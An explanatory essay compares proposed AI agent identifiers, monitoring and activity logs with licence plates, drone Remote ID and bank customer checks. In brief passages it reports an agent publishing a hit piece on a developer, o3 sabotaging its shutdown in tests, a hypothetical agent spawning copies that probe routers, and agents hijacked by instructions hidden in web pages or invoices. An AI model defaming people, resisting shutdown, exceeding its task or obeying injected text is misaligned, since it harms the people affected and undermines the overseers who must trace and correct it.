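# Vehicle registration and bank customer checks as models for AI agent identifiers

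## What Alan Chan and co-authors propose

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as making purchases or phone calls, with little human direction. An agent identifier is a unique string that refers to one running agent. Since 2024, Alan Chan, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and several groups of co-authors have proposed that agents carry such identifiers and that the companies involved with them keep records of what agents do. If an agent causes harm, people could then identify the agent and find a person or company to answer for it. The idea is often compared to license plates, or to the checks that banks must make on their customers under know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

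Without an arrangement like this, the victim may not know which agent acted, who runs it or whom to ask to stop it. In early 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python software library Matplotlib, rejected code that an agent had submitted, and the agent wrote and published an article attacking him. Shambaugh's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the agent as "of unknown ownership". Its operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched it between several AI models, so the company behind each model would probably have seen only part of what the agent did.

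The user is the person or organisation that gives an agent its instructions. The deployer is the organisation that runs the AI system and serves it to users, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, or Microsoft when it offers OpenAI's models in its own products. A service provider runs the website, bank interface or other service that the agent uses. An instance is one running copy of an AI system with its own user and history, roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently. For example, one may be booking a hotel while another has been hijacked by an attacker or has a user who wants to defraud people.

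### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures that could help outsiders learn who uses agents, where, how and for what: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper deals mainly with agents that a deployer runs, because a deployer can already see all of its system's inputs and outputs. Agents that users run for themselves are a harder case.

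In this paper, an identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows another party that an agent is involved. The deployer adds it, for example as a watermark in an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. The service provider, the other side of a transaction or another agent may then read it. The mark can be designed to identify one particular agent or to show only that some agent took part. The less specific kind would be enough for a person who wants to know whether a caller is human, or for a government that wants to count how often agents move money. It is nearly useless for tracing harm, because a bank that receives ten thousand requests with the same mark cannot use it to identify the fraudulent agent.

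Chan and colleagues would attach an "agent card" to each unique identifier. The card might list the system's safety test results, the instance's tools and permissions, and the people and companies involved, including the user. A regulator who heard that an agent was running a financial scam could match the identifier in the transactions to the card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

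Real-time monitoring means automated checks on an agent's activity as it happens. The deployer can check everything the agent does, while a service provider can check only the requests it receives. These checks suit clear rules, such as usage caps, limits on which tools an agent may use, or a ban on leaking sensitive data. A deployer might hold a large payment until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Monitoring need not leave a record, which matters to business customers who buy access to AI models on the condition that the deployer store nothing. Without a record, however, nobody can review the activity later, and the checks catch only what the deployer can recognise immediately. Agents that collude to raise prices, for example, may each look harmless. To catch them, a deployer would have to compare several agents at once and would need identifiers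 to know which of them had dealt with one another.

Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what an agent did. Both deployers and service providers can keep them. The deployer's log covers every service the agent used and can link a harmful act to a particular instruction from the user. The service provider's log shows more of what the agent did to that one service. The usefulness of either log depends on how detailed it is and how long the company keeps it, since harm may surface long after an agent has stopped. A user may also start a new agent on the same job with the same memory, in which case someone has to combine the two agents' logs to understand what happened.

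Agent identifiers could enable surveillance. If agents run most of a person's errands, a log of their activity would show almost everything that person does. Chan and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that each party get only the access it needs. Parties would receive totals where those are enough, records without names where possible, and names only after showing a compelling need. They cite as a precedent the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information on traders above a set size so that it can combine data across accounts and brokers.

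### An ID for each instance

The second 2024 paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), describes how one might build the identifier. It defines an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, where the system identifier is shared by every instance of a system and changes when the deployer swaps the underlying model, and the instance identifier is unique to one instance. An attribute is any information relevant to the instance, such as past incidents, test results, its background instructions, or its relations to other instances. For a first version, the paper suggests a system card (the published description of the system), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of parent and child instances.

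The proposal links the IDs of parent and child instances because agents can start other agents. Suppose a user tells one instance to run an influence campaign, and it creates many more, each of which targets one person. An investigator who catches one of them could follow the link to the instance that started it. The links are also used in ordinary chat sessions. If a user asks for a second version of an answer and continues from both, the two histories can diverge, so each gets its own ID with a link to the original. A saved session that the user reopens keeps its old ID because its past incidents are still relevant to how it may behave.

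The links are easy to break. A user can paste the text of an old session into a new one, and the deployer will see a new instance with no parent. To catch this, the deployer would have to compare a user's inputs across sessions, which Chan and colleagues think may be appropriate only in high-stakes domains. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards and open problems, identifies a deeper problem: anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once, so nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying it to hardware. This should be a much smaller problem for a deployer that keeps its weights secret than for anyone trying to identify instances of a freely downloadable model. Even so, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs fine enough to tell apart otherwise identical agents and sub-agents, so that each one's actions are logged under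 its own ID.

Access to an ID is decided separately from its contents, and different readers could see different attributes. The parties that deal directly with the instance would normally receive the ID along with its output. Auditors and regulators might get it later from those parties or from records. A bank that carries out an agent's payment should pass the ID on to the other party. Chan and colleagues think a user's identity may belong in an ID only in high-stakes settings, and that even there perhaps only government authorities should be able to read it.

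None of this helps if anyone can fake an ID. The authors consider three attacks and answer them with a digital signature, the technique that also secures websites. Whenever an instance produces an output, the deployer computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. It then signs the ID and the hash together with a private key that it alone holds:

signature = Sign(private key, ID + hash(output))

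The recipient gets the ID, the output and the signature, and checks them against the deployer's public key.

In tampering, an attacker alters the ID on its way to the recipient. The signature no longer matches the ID, so the check fails. In ID spoofing, the attacker invents an ID and presents it as the deployer's. This fails because the attacker lacks the deployer's private key, provided the recipient knows which public key is the deployer's. To establish that, Chan and co-authors turn to certificate authorities, the organisations that already vouch for the keys of websites. In instance spoofing, the attacker copies a genuine ID and its signature and attaches them to the output of another instance. To prevent this, the signature has to cover the output as well as the ID, so that a copied signature matches only the output for which the deployer made it.

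The deployer has to sign the whole of a request to a bank. If it signed only the closing bracket, an attacker could replace everything before the bracket and keep a valid signature. Signing the whole request would not stop someone from sending it twice, so the request would also need a time or a serial number. A user who deletes a comma from a signed text invalidates its ID, so IDs fit requests from an agent to a service better than prose that people will edit.

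A valid signature is also not evidence that the deployer is honest or that its information is correct. Chan and colleagues set aside the question of trust, but they illustrate the accuracy problem with OpenAI, which had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card since the first version.

### From a scam call to a user

Suppose an agent telephones someone and talks them into transferring money. If the calling service received an ID with the request to place the call and kept it, an investigator can find the ID in the call record and use its system identifier to find the deployer. The deployer can then look up the instance identifier in its own database and find the user account. If the deployer kept an activity log, the log shows what the user told the agent to do. If the instance had a parent, the investigator can follow the link to it, and from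 there to any other instances making similar calls.

Every step in that chain depends on somebody having kept a record, and the ID is only one of those records. In a case like this, the ID may only save time, since an investigator could often get the same answer by asking the calling service whose account placed the call and working back from there. But saving time matters if the same agent is still calling other people.

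The chain also ends at an account. The account may not have a real name behind it, depending on what the deployer asked for at sign-up, and a careful fraudster will have given a false one.

### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat that last step as a separate problem. They use "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world, and they divide attribution into three parts.

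Identity binding authenticates a legal identity, such as a person or a corporation, and links it to an agent or to something the agent did. Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can access, how much autonomy it has, and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. A user, a deployer or an outside auditor might make these claims, and others need a way to verify them. An agent ID refers to one instance of an agent and can include its certificates and the legal identity bound to it.

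An ID without identity binding has fewer uses, but a service can still use it to block a misbehaving instance, and an investigator can use it to connect a sub-agent with the agent that started it. Existing tools do this poorly because a log-in token works for only one service, while internet addresses change and several people may share one. Finding somebody who could pay damages requires identity binding. Even then, Chan and colleagues note, it remains unclear how to divide liability, since the manager who reviewed an employee's agent's actions and the company may bear some of the responsibility when that agent does harm.

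Binding need not make anyone's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Even so, thieves can steal identity data, and a loss of anonymity can deter whistleblowers. Chan and co-authors are also wary of certification, citing evidence from 2009 that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

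### Which comparison appears where

The two 2024 papers make very little use of license plates, although people often explain the proposal with them. Neither paper mentions car registration, even in its appendices. License plates came up when Daniel Filan interviewed Chan in *38.1*, a November 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP. Chan had offered an analogy to traffic safety, in which societies train drivers but also build roundabouts because drivers do not always act safely. Filan then sorted road measures into those that make the road easier to read, those that physically slow drivers down, and identification, with license plates as the main example.

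Filan had been thinking of catching bad drivers and punishing them afterwards. Chan replied that identification "works even if your agents are bad", because other agents can refuse to deal with the bad one. They can refuse before the harm occurs, and they don't need to know who owns the agent, only the reputation attached to its identifier. An attacker can shed that reputation by starting a new instance with a new ID, so *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that services limit what unfamiliar instances may do.

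The 2025 paper has one sentence on vehicle registration: "cars are associated to drivers through license plates and registries". It appears in the passage on identity binding, just after a suggestion to tag an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person who controls the agent. Chan and co-authors use other comparisons for the agent ID.

| Comparison | *Visibility into AI Agents* | *IDs for AI Systems* | Filan interview | *Infrastructure for AI Agents* |
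|---|---|---|---|---|
| License plates | No | No | Yes; the host raises them | One sentence, on identity binding |
| KYC checks | Brief, on proof of human identity | Brief, on who may see a user's identity | No | Brief, on existing log-ins |
| Aircraft tail numbers | No | Yes, a leading example | No | Brief, on agent IDs |
| Product serial numbers | No | Yes | No | Brief, on agent IDs |
| HTTPS certificates | Brief, on adoption | Yes, also as a technical model | Brief, as internet infrastructure | Yes, on adoption and certification |

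The aircraft comparison fits the 2024 design closely. A tail number identifies one particular plane, such as a Boeing 747, and a regulator or airline can use it to look up that plane's incident and maintenance history and judge its safety. The design takes its signature technique from HTTPS certificates, which assure a browser that a website's domain is authentic. HTTPS is also a model for how IDs might spread. No central authority forced websites to adopt it, but browsers began to warn users about sites without it. Chan and colleagues imagine that personal AI assistants could one day warn users about agents that lack an ID.

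Know-your-customer (KYC) checks play a smaller part in these proposals than later discussion suggests. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives them as an example of the identity checks a service could require before a high-risk action. *IDs for AI Systems* mentions them as a possible source of the user's identity. By 2025, Chan and co-authors treat them as a reason why the problem of attributing an agent's actions is already partly solved, because a bank has checked its customer and whatever an agent does in that customer's account is attributable to the customer by default.

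### What the authors recommend

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, the authors expressly decline to call for immediate implementation, but *IDs for AI Systems* calls for "limited experimentation". Services through which agents make financial transactions could slow down instances that present no ID, but should still let them in. The authors are cautious because of risks they list themselves. A company could track a user through an agent's ID as it does through cookies, and if agents with IDs dealt only with one another, people might have no real choice about having an ID.

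In the interview with Filan, Chan called IDs a relatively easy win but also asked, "is it actually a useful thing to do?" He suggested starting small and adjusting. An identifier with no user information might be enough while agents cause little trouble, but evidence of agents escaping their limits would justify requiring an accountable user.

Some of the reasoning depends on the limits of agents in 2024, when they failed at many simple tasks and had trouble with web pages made for people. The authors therefore expected users to prefer special interfaces for agents, where a service could ask for an ID. That incentive weakens once agents can use the same pages as people. The authors anticipated this, warning in 2025 that efforts to steer agents into separate channels could be time-sensitive.

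In a later talk, *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan imagines a stricter system in which a website uses anti-bot software to block every agent that does not provide a valid ID, though he calls enforcement an open question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "Traceable Identity" as a principle for agents. It calls for unique, verifiable identifiers, along with credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. It also calls on organisations to decide what happens to those credentials when an agent keeps running after the session in which its user authorised it.

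## Vehicle registration and license plates compared with agent IDs

Legislators introduced license plates because a motorist could injure someone and drive off before anyone learned who it was. In March 1903 the MP Sir Howard Vincent asked ministers to consider putting a conspicuous number on every car, as other European countries had, so that people hurt by cars could identify the owners (UK Parliament, 1903). That July, the Earl of Wemyss said in the House of Lords that motorists who "carried no distinctive mark" could knock people down and speed away (UK Parliament, 1903). In one of his examples, a car frightened a young woman's horse at Cheam, the horse threw her into a ditch, and the motorist drove on.

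Autocar's *Controversy over introduction of numberplates* collects objections to number plates. In 1900 the magazine had asked why motorists alone should bear "the mark of Cain". A year later 99% of the Automobile Club's members signed a manifesto in which they warned that numbers would make the public expect misconduct from motorists. One reader wanted only reckless drivers to carry numbers. Another feared that practical jokers and nervous passers-by would report his number without cause. This worry applies equally to agent IDs, since anyone who can read an identifier can use it to make a complaint.

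The club dropped its opposition in 1902 because the alternative was to keep the speed limit of 12 miles per hour. New York's motorists also gained something in return for registration. According to *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates* (Fabry 2016), they welcomed the state's 1901 registration law because local rules had differed from place to place, were hard to follow and often denied them equal rights with drivers of horses. The law also stopped local authorities from banning cars from their roads.

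New York at first let owners mark their cars with their initials. By 1903 too many motorists shared the same initials, and the state began to assign numbers. Massachusetts went further that year and issued the plates itself. Before then, according to Massachusetts RMV's *History of the Plate*, only Boston had required registration, and owners there made their own plates. A name that an agent gives itself, such as its model and version, has the same weakness as initials because many agents share it and any agent can use it.

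### The plate, the register and the VIN

The UK's *Motor Car Act 1903* already had most parts of a modern registration system. County councils kept the registers and gave each car a separate number. The car had to display a mark showing the number and the council, so a stranger could note it without knowing whose car it was, and the police would know which register to search. It was an offence to drive an unregistered car or one with a missing or obscured mark, although drivers had a defence if they had taken all reasonable steps to keep the mark visible. Forging a mark was also an offence. A constable who saw someone driving recklessly in an unmarked car could arrest them on the spot.

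The two-part mark resembles the identifier in *IDs for AI Systems*, except that the council takes the deployer's place. The Act also let a car maker or dealer hold one general mark and move it among cars out on trial. This mark could not identify the car, but it could identify a business with known premises. Unlike a label that reads only "an AI agent did this", a shared mark can therefore support accountability if someone answerable holds it.

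A license plate belongs to a registration and may change when the car is sold, but the vehicle identification number (VIN) stays with the car. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, requires a VIN to have 17 characters and forbids any two vehicles made within a 60-year period from sharing one. The manufacturer must mark the VIN indelibly on a part that would be removed only for repair, or on a plate permanently attached to such a part. On a passenger car, it must be legible through the glass from outside. CarsXE's *49 CFR Part 565*, a vendor guide, describes what the last eight characters contain.

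| Part of the VIN | Positions | What it gives | Nearest part of an agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer identifier | 1–3 | Maker and type of vehicle | System identifier |
| Attributes | 4–8 | For a car: line, body, engine and restraints | System identifier and system card |
| Check digit | 9 | A test for copying errors | None; the signature does a different job |
| Vehicle identifier | 10–17 | Model year, plant and production sequence | Instance identifier |

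To compute the check digit, the maker gives each character a value, multiplies it by a weight for its position, adds the products and divides by 11. The remainder is the check digit, with X standing for 10. In NHTSA's worked example, the products add up to 411, which leaves a remainder of 4. The check digit catches most writing errors, but anyone can compute it, so a correct one, unlike a deployer's signature, is no evidence that the number is genuine.

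NHTSA says one purpose of the VIN is to improve recall campaigns. A maker that finds a fault in one plant's output can use VINs to identify the affected cars. A system identifier could likewise be used to find every instance of a flawed AI system, even if none had yet done harm.

A workshop that alters a car must keep the car's original VIN, but an agent's system identifier changes when the deployer swaps the underlying model. The schemes also differ in who assigns the identifier. When several firms build a vehicle in stages, the maker of the incomplete vehicle assigns the VIN. The closest counterpart for an agent would be the model's developer, but in Chan and co-authors' design the deployer issues the ID. If a deployer builds on another company's model, the identifier alone may not show whose model it is.

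### Owner, driver and hijacker

License plates and registries identify the person who registered a car, who may not be the person driving it. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Registration of motor vehicles and trailers*, the registrant is the owner or, if the registrar is satisfied that there is a lease, the lessee. The 2025 paper's remark that plates and registries associate cars with drivers omits the step from registrant to driver.

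The law closes this gap by placing duties on the owner. The 1903 Act required owners to give any information that might identify a reckless driver who had refused to give a name. Section 172 of the UK Parliament's *Road Traffic Act 1988* requires the keeper, the person who has charge of the car, to tell the police who was driving if they allege one of a wide range of offences. A keeper who receives a written notice has 28 days to answer, and failing to answer is an offence. Keepers have a defence if they did not know who was driving and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. To use that defence, a company must also show that it kept no record of its drivers and that not keeping one was reasonable.

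The rule for companies may be the part of motoring law most worth copying for agents. A deployer is much like a firm with a pool of vans, since it runs the agents while many different users direct them. An equivalent rule would require the deployer to name the account behind an instance and would penalise it if, without good reason, it had no record. Otherwise the deployer could answer that it no longer knows whose instance it was, and the ID would be of little use to a victim.

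The comparison is weaker when it comes to who is driving. A motorist steers the car, but an agent makes most of its own decisions, so its user is more like an owner with a chauffeur. When the House of Lords debated that case in 1903, Lord Heneage wanted owners to be liable for reckless driving if they were in the car and permitted it. The government replied that the law already treated anyone who aided an offence as a principal offender, and the amendment lost by 95 votes to 17. The government's answer depends on the owner knowing what the chauffeur is doing. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight may know nothing about what it does, and there is no human driver to fine instead.

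A hijacked agent can also be harder to notice than a stolen car. The owner of a stolen car usually notices the theft and reports it, and the plate helps the police find the car. An attacker who hijacks an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads, leaves it running in the user's account. The deployer keeps signing its outputs with a valid ID, so the first sign of trouble may be a complaint from the victim. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could certify that such an attack took place, much as a police report records a theft. The auditor would probably need the activity log to do so.

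IDs can also help attackers hijack agents. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers can use leaked records of the activity attached to an ID to pick out the agents most worth attacking, then plant instructions on the websites those agents often visit.

### A hit-and-run and a swarm

Suppose a car hits a cyclist and drives off. A witness notes the plate, and the police search the register and send the keeper a section 172 notice. The keeper replies that her brother had borrowed the car. The police can then question him and examine the car for damage. People may lie at any of these stages, but all their statements are about one car that was in one place at the time.

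*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of harm by AI agents in 2030. A user lets Claude, Anthropic's AI, improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a cluster of small open-source Qwen agents that probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The trail leads to an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

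Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity for AIs. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, the person or company it acted for. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. Car registration has only ever needed thin identity, because the law does not try to deter the car itself.

Thin identity does not require an investigator to find the copy at fault. If the original agent and its 17 copies all worked for one user, any of their IDs would lead to the same account, and the links between parent and child instances would confirm it. The story is harder because agents working for other people were also involved, including those of a mapping service called MeshBoost. Unlike a build number that the agent merely states, a signed ID on the fatal routing decision would show whether the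 deployer's system had produced it and for which account. If a Qwen agent runs on somebody's own machine, there may be no deployer to ask. Once investigators have the user's name, they still need the logs of individual instances to judge whether that user was careless.

The case for thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues argue that people often cannot foresee or monitor what their agents do, so penalizing only people will fail to deter many harms. A penalty on an agent works only if it frustrates the goals that led to the harm. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Copies of an agent might be like the twins in either case.

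There is a little evidence on how current models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when testers told them in the prompt that no other copy existed. Some models may treat a surviving copy as a kind of continuation of themselves, but a reaction to one line in a prompt is weak evidence of a stable goal.

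Cars do not split into several cars or merge with one another, and they do not usually disappear when a trip ends. Owners do replace parts, which raises the question of how much of a car can change before it is a different car. The VIN rule settles this by attaching the number to a part that normally stays in place. An agent has no obvious equivalent, because its model weights, instructions and memory can each change, and a user or deployer can copy one without the others. A rule could still pick one of them, as *IDs for AI Systems* does when it gives a reopened session its old ID. That would be enough to trace a user, but it would not ensure that a penalty reached the right set of goals.

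Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people own and AIs run. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. AIs in charge of an A-corp could lose its money and computing power by sharing control with AIs that had other aims, so Arbel and colleagues expect each company to become a unit with coherent goals. This is a forecast about how AIs would behave in a market that nobody has tried. The proposal's public record of who owns each company does not depend on that forecast. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) doubt that legal personhood is necessary. They argue that existing liability and company law might be enough, and that people could use the new entities to escape blame.

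### Missing plates and the drone precedent

Every car on the road should have a plate, so a car without one is easy for police to spot. An agent without an ID is harder to spot because it can pass for a person or ordinary software, neither of which carries an ID. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic was non-human. Chan and colleagues expect that a service that deals only with agents could require IDs, but one that also deals with conventional programs would struggle to. As a stopgap, they suggest a test like a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to screen out bots. Such a test works only as long as agents behave differently from people and other software.

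A criminal can copy the plate number of a similar car, and any camera fines will then go to that car's innocent keeper. Agent IDs should be harder to counterfeit, because a signature copied from one output does not match another output.

Drones are a closer precedent than cars because the operator may be out of sight and nobody on the ground can read a number on the aircraft. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule of 2021, most drones that require registration must broadcast an identifier by radio, along with their position and that of the control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal. Only the agency's records link the identifier to a name, and authorised law enforcement can consult them. The rule also allows some drones to broadcast a session ID instead of their serial number, which prevents onlookers from linking one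 flight to the next but still allows the agency to do so.

Drone operators had to comply with Remote ID from September 2023, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) held off enforcement until March 2024 because many operators could not yet get the equipment. In June 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that the state, local and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations. The FAA was still building the system that would let police look up a drone's registration, and had no timeline for releasing it. The same could easily happen with agent IDs, and deployers could be attaching identifiers long before a bank's fraud team or a local police force can quickly look them up. Agent IDs also lack one advantage of Remote ID, which is that people can see or hear a drone even when it broadcasts nothing.

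### Tracking and pseudonymous identifiers

A single passer-by learns little from a license plate, but anyone who holds the records from automatic plate-reading cameras can reconstruct a car's movements without consulting the vehicle register. British police cameras record tens of millions of plates a day, and forces can keep the records for up to a year. Agent IDs would be machine-readable from the start, so services willing to pool their logs could track agents in the same way without new equipment.

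Restrictions on access to vehicle registers protect owners' personal details. In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after a private investigator obtained her address from California's motor vehicle records. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 now bars US states from releasing personal information from these records except for listed purposes, including law enforcement, insurance and court proceedings. Britain's licensing agency releases registered keepers' details to anyone with "reasonable cause", and private parking companies request them often. Neither rule stops a camera network from tracking a plate number without knowing who owns the vehicle.

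The proposal that Hadfield and colleagues published in August 2026 addresses both dangers. It came out of a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would tie it to a legally responsible person or company and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a license plate because it means little by itself, but others can ask the registry to trace it. In existing log-in standards, "pairwise" means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user. If the registries follow that practice, two shops could not combine their records of one person's agent by matching identifiers.

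The registry would also hold an agent profile listing the models the agent uses and their test results, the principal, and what the agent has authority to do. The other party to a transaction could check nothing, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular items from the profile. A large transfer might require proof of authority, while a small purchase might require nothing. A neutral third party could hold sensitive data and release it only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation.

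This privacy would make it harder for services to warn each other about bad agents. Chan said that agents could refuse to deal with a bad one, but that depends on a reputation tied to its identifier. If every service sees a different identifier, a shop that catches a fraudulent agent has no identifier that the next shop would recognize, so warnings would have to go through the registry. The registry would then be the only place where someone could piece together a person's whole trail, so its security and access rules would matter a great deal.

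Hadfield and colleagues say that an ID system must handle agents that split, copy themselves or merge, and must work whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They do not explain how a registry would issue identifiers to 17 copies that will exist for less than an hour. Registration would be voluntary at first, and a malicious operator would have no reason to register. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face could eventually be traced to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues expect that a malicious operator would hide its involvement.

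## Bank customer checks and records compared with agent IDs

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require US banks to ask anyone opening an ordinary account who they are. The rules are part of the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau, runs the system. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers* describes the Act as a 1970 law on reporting currency and foreign transactions, together with later amendments that include the Patriot Act of 2001. The duty to identify customers comes from Section 326 of the Patriot Act, according to FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements under Section 326*.

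Other countries have similar rules largely because of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. It publishes recommendations, assesses countries against them and lists those that fall short. It cannot make law, but foreign banks become wary of dealing with the countries it lists.

### From opening an account to reporting a suspicion

Before a bank opens an account, it must get the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. It then has a "reasonable time" to verify these details. The rule, published online in the eCFR as *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, lets the bank inspect a passport or driving licence, or compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database. The bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer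 is. It must also have written procedures for cases where it cannot form that belief, covering when to refuse or close the account and when to report the customer.

A bank may let customers use an account before it has finished checking them. That is tolerable for an account that will last for years, but an agent may finish its work within minutes. The check would therefore have to come earlier and apply to the user, who could then start any number of agents.

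A company can hide who owns and runs it. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) therefore introduced a duty for banks to identify a company's "beneficial owners". eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines these as everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. If five people own 20% each, the bank needs only the name of the person who helps run the company. The bank may also accept the company's information about its owners unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it.

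In 2026, US regulators relaxed the rule that banks must check who owns a company each time it opens an account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) explains that, since a FinCEN order of 13 February, banks have had to check only when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the old information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. In November, FinCEN proposed making the change permanent, with comments due by 19 January 2027, according to Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times a Year*. Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, reports that FinCEN also permanently exempted US businesses from disclosing their owners to a government database that banks had hoped to use to check what companies tell them. An agent ID that names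 only a company would also leave it unclear who is responsible, because the company might be a shell.

Once the account is open, the eCFR text on banks' anti-money-laundering programs requires the bank to keep monitoring it "to identify and report suspicious transactions". The threshold for a suspicious activity report has long been $5,000, and the bank normally has 30 days after detecting the activity to file one. Banks also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they suspect anything. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed an overhaul of these programs, partly to reduce the burden of compliance.

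Banks must keep a record of transfers of $3,000 or more, and the "Travel Rule" requires the sender's bank to pass identifying details to the next bank in the chain. In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). FinCEN also dropped a matching change to the Travel Rule. The Travel Rule is the most similar of these bank duties to an agent ID because the identifying details accompany the transaction.

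| Bank's duty | US rule | Nearest agent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Details before opening, verification within a reasonable time | Identity binding |
| Find a company's real owners | Owners of 25% or more, plus one person in control | Identity binding, where the user is a company |
| Monitor transactions | Ongoing, with suspicious activity reports from $5,000 | Real-time monitoring |
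| Keep customer records | Identifying details for five years after the account closes | The deployer's account records |
| Record transfers and pass on details | $3,000 or more | Activity logs, and the ID sent with a request |

A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but a deployer that holds a suspicious payment until the user confirms it, as Chan and co-authors suggest, alerts the user at once. That is the right response if the agent has malfunctioned or an attacker has hijacked it, but it warns the user if the user is the criminal.

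### The financial precedents in the 2024 papers

Both 2024 papers cite a record-keeping rule from outside the system of bank customer checks. Chan and colleagues cite 12 CFR 1026.25 for the claim that financial institutions must keep records for set periods. That consumer-lending rule is part of Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, and has nothing to do with money laundering. It requires lenders to keep evidence that they complied with the act, generally for two years and longer for some mortgage records. The citation supports the narrow point about set periods, but the rule exists to check on the lender. Its counterpart for AI agents would be a duty on deployers to keep evidence of their own good conduct.

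*Visibility into AI Agents* also cites two Securities and Exchange Commission rules on brokers' records, which are much closer to an activity log. For each customer order, a broker must write a memorandum showing the terms, the account, the time the order arrived and who entered or accepted it. Firms keep these memoranda for three years. An investigator can therefore see whose account an order came from and who handled it, and an agent's log would need to show both.

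The third precedent is the large-trader reporting system that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) uses to watch for manipulation in futures markets. Every day, brokers and clearing firms report the positions of each trader who holds at least a set number of contracts in a commodity. They also identify who owns and controls the account. The CFTC has to combine these reports because no broker can see what a trader holds elsewhere.

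A user who spreads a job over four deployers creates the same problem, because each deployer might verify the user perfectly and still see only a quarter of the activity. A large-trader system for agents would combine records only for users above a threshold, such as a number of simultaneous agents or a total value of payments. The large-trader system may be the most useful financial precedent in the papers, although Chan and colleagues give it only a sentence.

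### One verified customer and 100 sub-agents

Suppose the owner of a small importer has passed every check at her bank. She tells an agent to pay the month's invoices but to ask her before paying anything over $5,000. The agent starts 100 sub-agents, one for each supplier. Arbel and colleagues cite a Chinese AI model, Kimi K2.5, that can already direct up to 100 sub-agents. One invoice contains hidden instructions, and the sub-agent that reads it sends $9,000 to a thief.

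The bank knows whose money has gone, but if the sub-agents all used the same log-in, it cannot tell from its records which of them made the payment or that the sub-agent had no authority to make it. Checking the owner's identity again would not reveal either fact. Arbel and colleagues compare KYC to thin identity, which is what the bank has here.

An ID on the payment request would identify the sub-agent, and the deployer's log would show the invoice it had read and the limit the owner had set. To stop the payment, the bank would have needed to see that limit in the request. Banks keep lists of the people who may sign for a company, but nobody keeps a similar list for 100 programs that will stop running by the afternoon. The customer identification rule mentions signatories only as people the bank may look into when it cannot otherwise verify the company.

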